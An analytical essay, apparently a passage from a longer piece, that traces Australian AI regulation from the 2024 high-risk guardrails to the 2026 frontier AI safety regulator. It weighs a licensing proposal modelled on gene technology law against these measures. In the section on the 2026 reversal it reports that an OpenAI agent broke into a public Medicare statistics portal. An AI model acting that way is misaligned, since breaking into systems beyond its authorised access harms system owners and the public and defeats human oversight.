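The scheme's record on innovation is mixed. In 2011 a reform moved many clinical trials of modified cell therapies out of licensing and left them to biosafety committees, and experts credited it with attracting trials to Australia. This supports the argument that a strict regime can relax as evidence builds. It is weaker support for the lab's claim that regulation saves innovation, because the benefit came from removing a licence requirement. Yusoff accepted that a similar approach would probably curb innovation and uptake in AI. Relaxation can also be very slow. Glyphosate-tolerant canola came off the licensing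 system in 2024–25, after more than 20 years under a commercial licence, whereas few AI products stay the same for even two years.

### From safety to rights

Even a well-staffed AI licensing body might fail to protect rights if it copied the Gene Technology Act closely. That Act's object does not mention discrimination, privacy or dignity. Its assessors ask whether an organism could cause disease or spread. Biologists can usually agree on what would count as harm, but there is no such agreement about fairness. Yusoff gives the example of a diagnostic system that detects disease less often in one group of patients. A developer could equalise the results by diagnosing fewer people in every other group, which would satisfy some definitions of fairness without helping any patients.

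Yusoff answered that separate technical and ethics committees could handle such questions as standards change. Australia would need a stronger ethics committee than it has now, and the regulator would need a duty to consult it before approving systems that affect people's rights. Parliament would also have to add rights to the regulator's object, giving up the single, measurable purpose that makes the present scheme easy to run.

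A licence is a judgment about a system as a whole. A regulator could reasonably approve a loan model that treats nearly everyone fairly, and the model could still discriminate against one applicant. She would need to find out what happened, challenge the decision and obtain a remedy without depending on the regulator to take up her case. The gene technology model offers her little help with this. The two digital-rights groups proposed explanations, appeals and rights to sue, which would help her and which Parliament could enact with or without a licensing scheme.

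## How the arguments fared, from the 2024 guardrails to the 2026 regulator

The Australian Government first answered the consultation on 17 January 2024, in an interim response that accepted part of the case against voluntary rules. It concluded that existing laws probably did not prevent AI harms before they occurred, and that the response to harms afterwards also needed more work. It said it would consider mandatory safeguards for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, and would leave low-risk uses largely alone.

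This was not a promise to legislate, because elsewhere in the same document the government said it would consider "whether" mandatory safeguards were appropriate. Its immediate steps were a voluntary safety standard, talks with industry about voluntary labels for AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group.

The government also recorded several objections to a risk-based approach from the submissions, including that organisations assessing themselves would underestimate risk and that Australia had no suitable regulator to run such a scheme. The lab later said much the same, but the text of the interim response does not name it. The government credited a different research centre, ADM+S, for its account of the harms that can arise at each stage of an AI system's life. Campbell (2024) reports in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* that the government also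 cited a report on generative AI co-led by Julian Thomas and Jean Burgess.

### The September 2024 proposals

The department went further on 5 September 2024, when it published its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. It reported an "overwhelming view" in the 2023 submissions that voluntary compliance with the AI Ethics Principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings.

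A system could count as high-risk because of its known or foreseeable use. An organisation would have to consider possible harm to a person's human rights, physical or mental health, safety or legal position, and to groups of people, the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would then have to consider how severe and widespread the harm might be.

The department proposed a separate category for advanced general-purpose models because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. It asked whether the guardrails should apply to all such models, and whether to identify the riskiest by the amount of computation, expert advice or some other test.

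The bank's loan-scoring model shows what would have changed. In the 2023 draft it fell in the middle tier. In 2024 the department listed finance among the essential services to which AI could affect a person's access, so the bank would have struggled to argue that its model was not high-risk. It would then have come under ten mandatory guardrails, which required organisations to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, including a plan for complying with the rules;
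2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect the system and manage the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system and monitor it after release;
5. make sure that people can control it or intervene;
6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge the system's use or outcomes;
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain;
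9. keep records that let third parties check compliance;
10. complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the guardrails.

The department wanted to place each duty on whichever developer or deployer could best prevent the harm. It offered three ways to make the duties law. Parliament could write them into existing laws one sector at a time, pass framework legislation and amend other laws to match, or pass an AI Act for the whole economy. The third option would have included an independent AI regulator.

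The department did not choose among them. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy, preferred the framework. In its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, the office broadly supported the guardrails but warned that an AI-specific regulator could duplicate the work of existing regulators and cause confusion.

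The government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth noted in *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* that the standard closely matched the mandatory guardrails. The first nine items were essentially the same, but the tenth asked organisations to engage with the people their systems affect instead of requiring them to prove compliance through a conformity assessment.

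### How accurate was the lab's criticism?

Powles and Yusoff correctly objected in October 2024 that developers would decide whether their own systems were high-risk. The department wrote its principles to guide assessment "by organisations" and did not propose that an official confirm each result. It asked whether a list of high-risk uses, as in the European and Canadian approaches, would give more certainty. A list would leave companies less room to argue, but they would still have to decide whether their products were on it.

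Powles and Yusoff also described the test as a "high hurdle" and called the risks behind it "endemic" to large-scale AI systems. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If the risks are endemic, most large systems should count as high-risk, and a developer who denied that its system was high-risk would have a weak case.

They next objected that companies would mostly need to show that they had internal processes. That describes the guardrails on accountability, risk management and record-keeping fairly well, but not the duties to inform users, share information with other organisations and let people challenge decisions, which all involve someone outside the company.

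They concluded that the proposal contained no oversight, consequences, refusal or redress. Taken literally, this is wrong on at least two of the four, but the proposal's lack of detail gave them good reason to worry.

The ninth guardrail would have provided some oversight by letting third parties check a company's records. The conformity assessment under the tenth guardrail was the weak point, because a developer could have carried it out itself instead of using an outside body or a regulator, and the department had not decided when an outsider would be required. If the bank could certify its own loan model, the tenth guardrail would have added little to its internal review.

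The department wrote that Australia needed "effective regulation and enforcement", and all three of its options involved legislation, but it was still consulting on the form of the law and had not set out penalties. Powles and Yusoff could reasonably criticise this omission, but they judged a consultation paper as though it were a finished bill.

Their argument about refusal was stronger. The bank would not have needed an official's approval before using its model, and an applicant would have had no general right to avoid it. However, the department asked whether to ban some uses outright, so it was at least considering a limited form of refusal.

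Redress is the most complicated of the four. The seventh guardrail would have required organisations to have a process for challenging automated decisions. The technology journalist Abbott (2024), in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, described it as a right to challenge those decisions, but the bank would have run the process itself, and the applicant would have gained no entitlement to compensation or a different result.

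The department knew that existing remedies were inadequate. It listed enforcement gaps where remedies were missing or indirect, and noted that people found it hard in practice to prove their claims. But it concentrated on preventing harm, partly because litigation is often slow and expensive. Greater transparency would help people use the legal rights they already had.

This would have helped an applicant with a discrimination claim find evidence for it. It would have helped an applicant whom the model rejected because of a data error much less, since information about the model would not have given him a right to a new decision.

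### How the guardrails stalled

The proposal at first gained support in Parliament. In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI, which was the department's third option. It also recommended adding a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses to the principles, including general-purpose models. This would have addressed part of the lab's complaint about self-classification, because a developer of a listed system could not have classified it as lower risk.

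The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, took the opposite view. In an interim report of August 2025, it advised the government to pause the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps. The commission wanted the government to fix those laws first and make AI-specific rules only as a last resort, because badly designed rules could discourage investment and slow the spread of useful technology.

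A good argument for this order is that many harms from AI are already illegal when a person causes them, and a new statute could repeat duties that a bank or hospital already has. But the department had described the main gaps a year earlier, including unclear responsibility between developers and deployers and the lack of rules on how developers train their models. A more detailed review could show which statutes to amend, but it could also delay any amendment for years, leaving people with no better protection in the meantime.

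The government's position was closer to the commission's. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators rather than adopting the ten guardrails as a package of new law. A new AI Safety Institute would support the regulators by testing models and advising government, but it had no power to punish companies.

Ministers gave the Senate committee the same answer in early 2026, although the committee had asked for something quite different. They wrote in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI) Government response* (2026) that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with risks from AI.

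The department continued its voluntary work and published the simpler *Guidance for AI Adoption* in October 2025, while the mandatory version was still waiting for a decision. This sequence is probably the best evidence for the lab's complaint that Australia kept producing guidance on the same principles. By early 2026 the government had considered mandatory duties for high-risk AI for more than two years without enacting the package.

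### The 2026 reversal

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a change of direction in July 2026. He promised legislation for national AI standards, which a new Office of AI in his department would draft, according to *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Much of the plan concerned data centres' energy use and payment for Australian artists and writers whose work AI companies use. In the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*, the government also promised to "keep Australians safe", but safety was one of several aims.

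About a week later, ministers published a separate list of safety priorities. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy. His summary of the list included a digital duty of care, safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, a framework for automated decisions by government, and consultation on further privacy reforms.

The plan for a safety regulator came after OpenAI told the government in September that one of its agents had broken into a public Medicare statistics portal in June. The government commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November it published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The same day, Albanese announced that the standards law would create a regulator for "frontier" AI companies, meaning those that develop the most advanced models.

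*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six duties these companies would have. They would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, and tell the government about cybersecurity incidents. They would also have to allow independent assessment of their models, maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, and adapt as the rules and technology change.

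The regulator could seek "significant penalties", but the government had not given details, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The department's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a recommendation to consider a criminal "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government accepted the recommendation, but agreed only to consider the offence.

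Albanese exaggerated when he called Australia "the first mover in this space". The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

Australia's duties are not yet law. The government had set no date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), although in July Albanese expected to bring the standards legislation to Parliament in early 2027. The comparison below therefore covers two proposals, and the bill could differ from the announcement.

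| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and possibly all general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies |
| Who checks | The developer, an outside body or a regulator | The AI Safety Institute |
| Penalties | Undecided | Promised, but without amounts |
| Power to stop a system | No general approval stage; possible bans on some uses | No licensing power announced |
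| Remedy for affected people | A process run by the organisation | None announced |

The 2026 plan meets the lab's demand for oversight much better than the guardrails did, because a frontier developer could not satisfy the duty of independent assessment by checking its own model. The lab might still object that the institute is part of the department responsible for supporting Australian industry. Powles and Yusoff admired the gene technology regulator partly because it had a single mission. The new regulator may also have a single mission, but it would depend on tests from an institute whose department does not.

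The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set clear capability requirements for the people who test models and investigate incidents. This is a practical objection, because a legal power to inspect a model is of little use if the inspectors cannot understand it.

The proposed consequences are also stronger. Albanese promised a regulator with penalties, whereas in 2024 the department had only asked which legal route to take. Until the bill appears, nobody can tell whether a fine would matter to a company as large as OpenAI.

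The lab gets much less of what it wanted on refusal. Frontier companies that want to operate in Australia would have to meet the standards, so repeated breaches might eventually threaten their access to the market. But the government has announced no equivalent of a gene technology licence.

The plan does least for the people affected by AI. A bank that buys a loan-scoring model would have no new duties, because it isn't a frontier developer. Many such models are also far too simple to count as frontier AI. Even if the model came from a frontier company, the six duties would not give a rejected applicant an explanation, an appeal or a right to sue. The July priorities, especially the privacy reforms, might eventually help, but ministers had promised consultation on those and had not announced a remedy. The 2024 proposal, which the lab dismissed, would have given the applicant more on this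 point.

### Agreement and influence

By November 2026 the government agreed with the lab that voluntary commitments from the most powerful AI companies were not enough, though this does not mean the lab persuaded it.

The lab's best opportunity was the design of the 2024 guardrails, but other academics had a more direct role. The department developed them with a temporary AI Expert Group, whose members included Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson of ADM+S, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024). Powles was not a member. Weatherall had led one of the first outside projects that the lab supported, on remedies in private law, so the lab's ideas could have reached the group through her. But as an established scholar of technology law, she would have known that remedies mattered without the lab's influence.

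The timing also makes influence less likely. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reported that the consultation on the guardrails closed on 4 October 2024 and that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October. Powles and Yusoff's article first appeared on 14 October, ten days after the deadline. Officials could still have read it, but it could not have shaped the paper it criticised.

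Even the comparison with gene technology was not new to the government. In September, the department had pointed out that Australia had rules for the early development of gene and nuclear technologies but few for AI. Powles and Yusoff took the idea much further, but the government has not adopted their model.

The events of 2026 offer a simpler explanation. The government tied the new regulator to the OpenAI incident and the review that followed, and the duties to report incidents and maintain security controls are a direct response to that incident. But the incident cannot explain the whole change, because Albanese had promised a standards law in July, two months before OpenAI reported the breach. He had also warned that month against leaving Australia's sovereignty and security to "foreign monopolies". National security and control over foreign companies seem to have moved the government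 more than the lab's concern for people who have no remedy when an AI system harms them.
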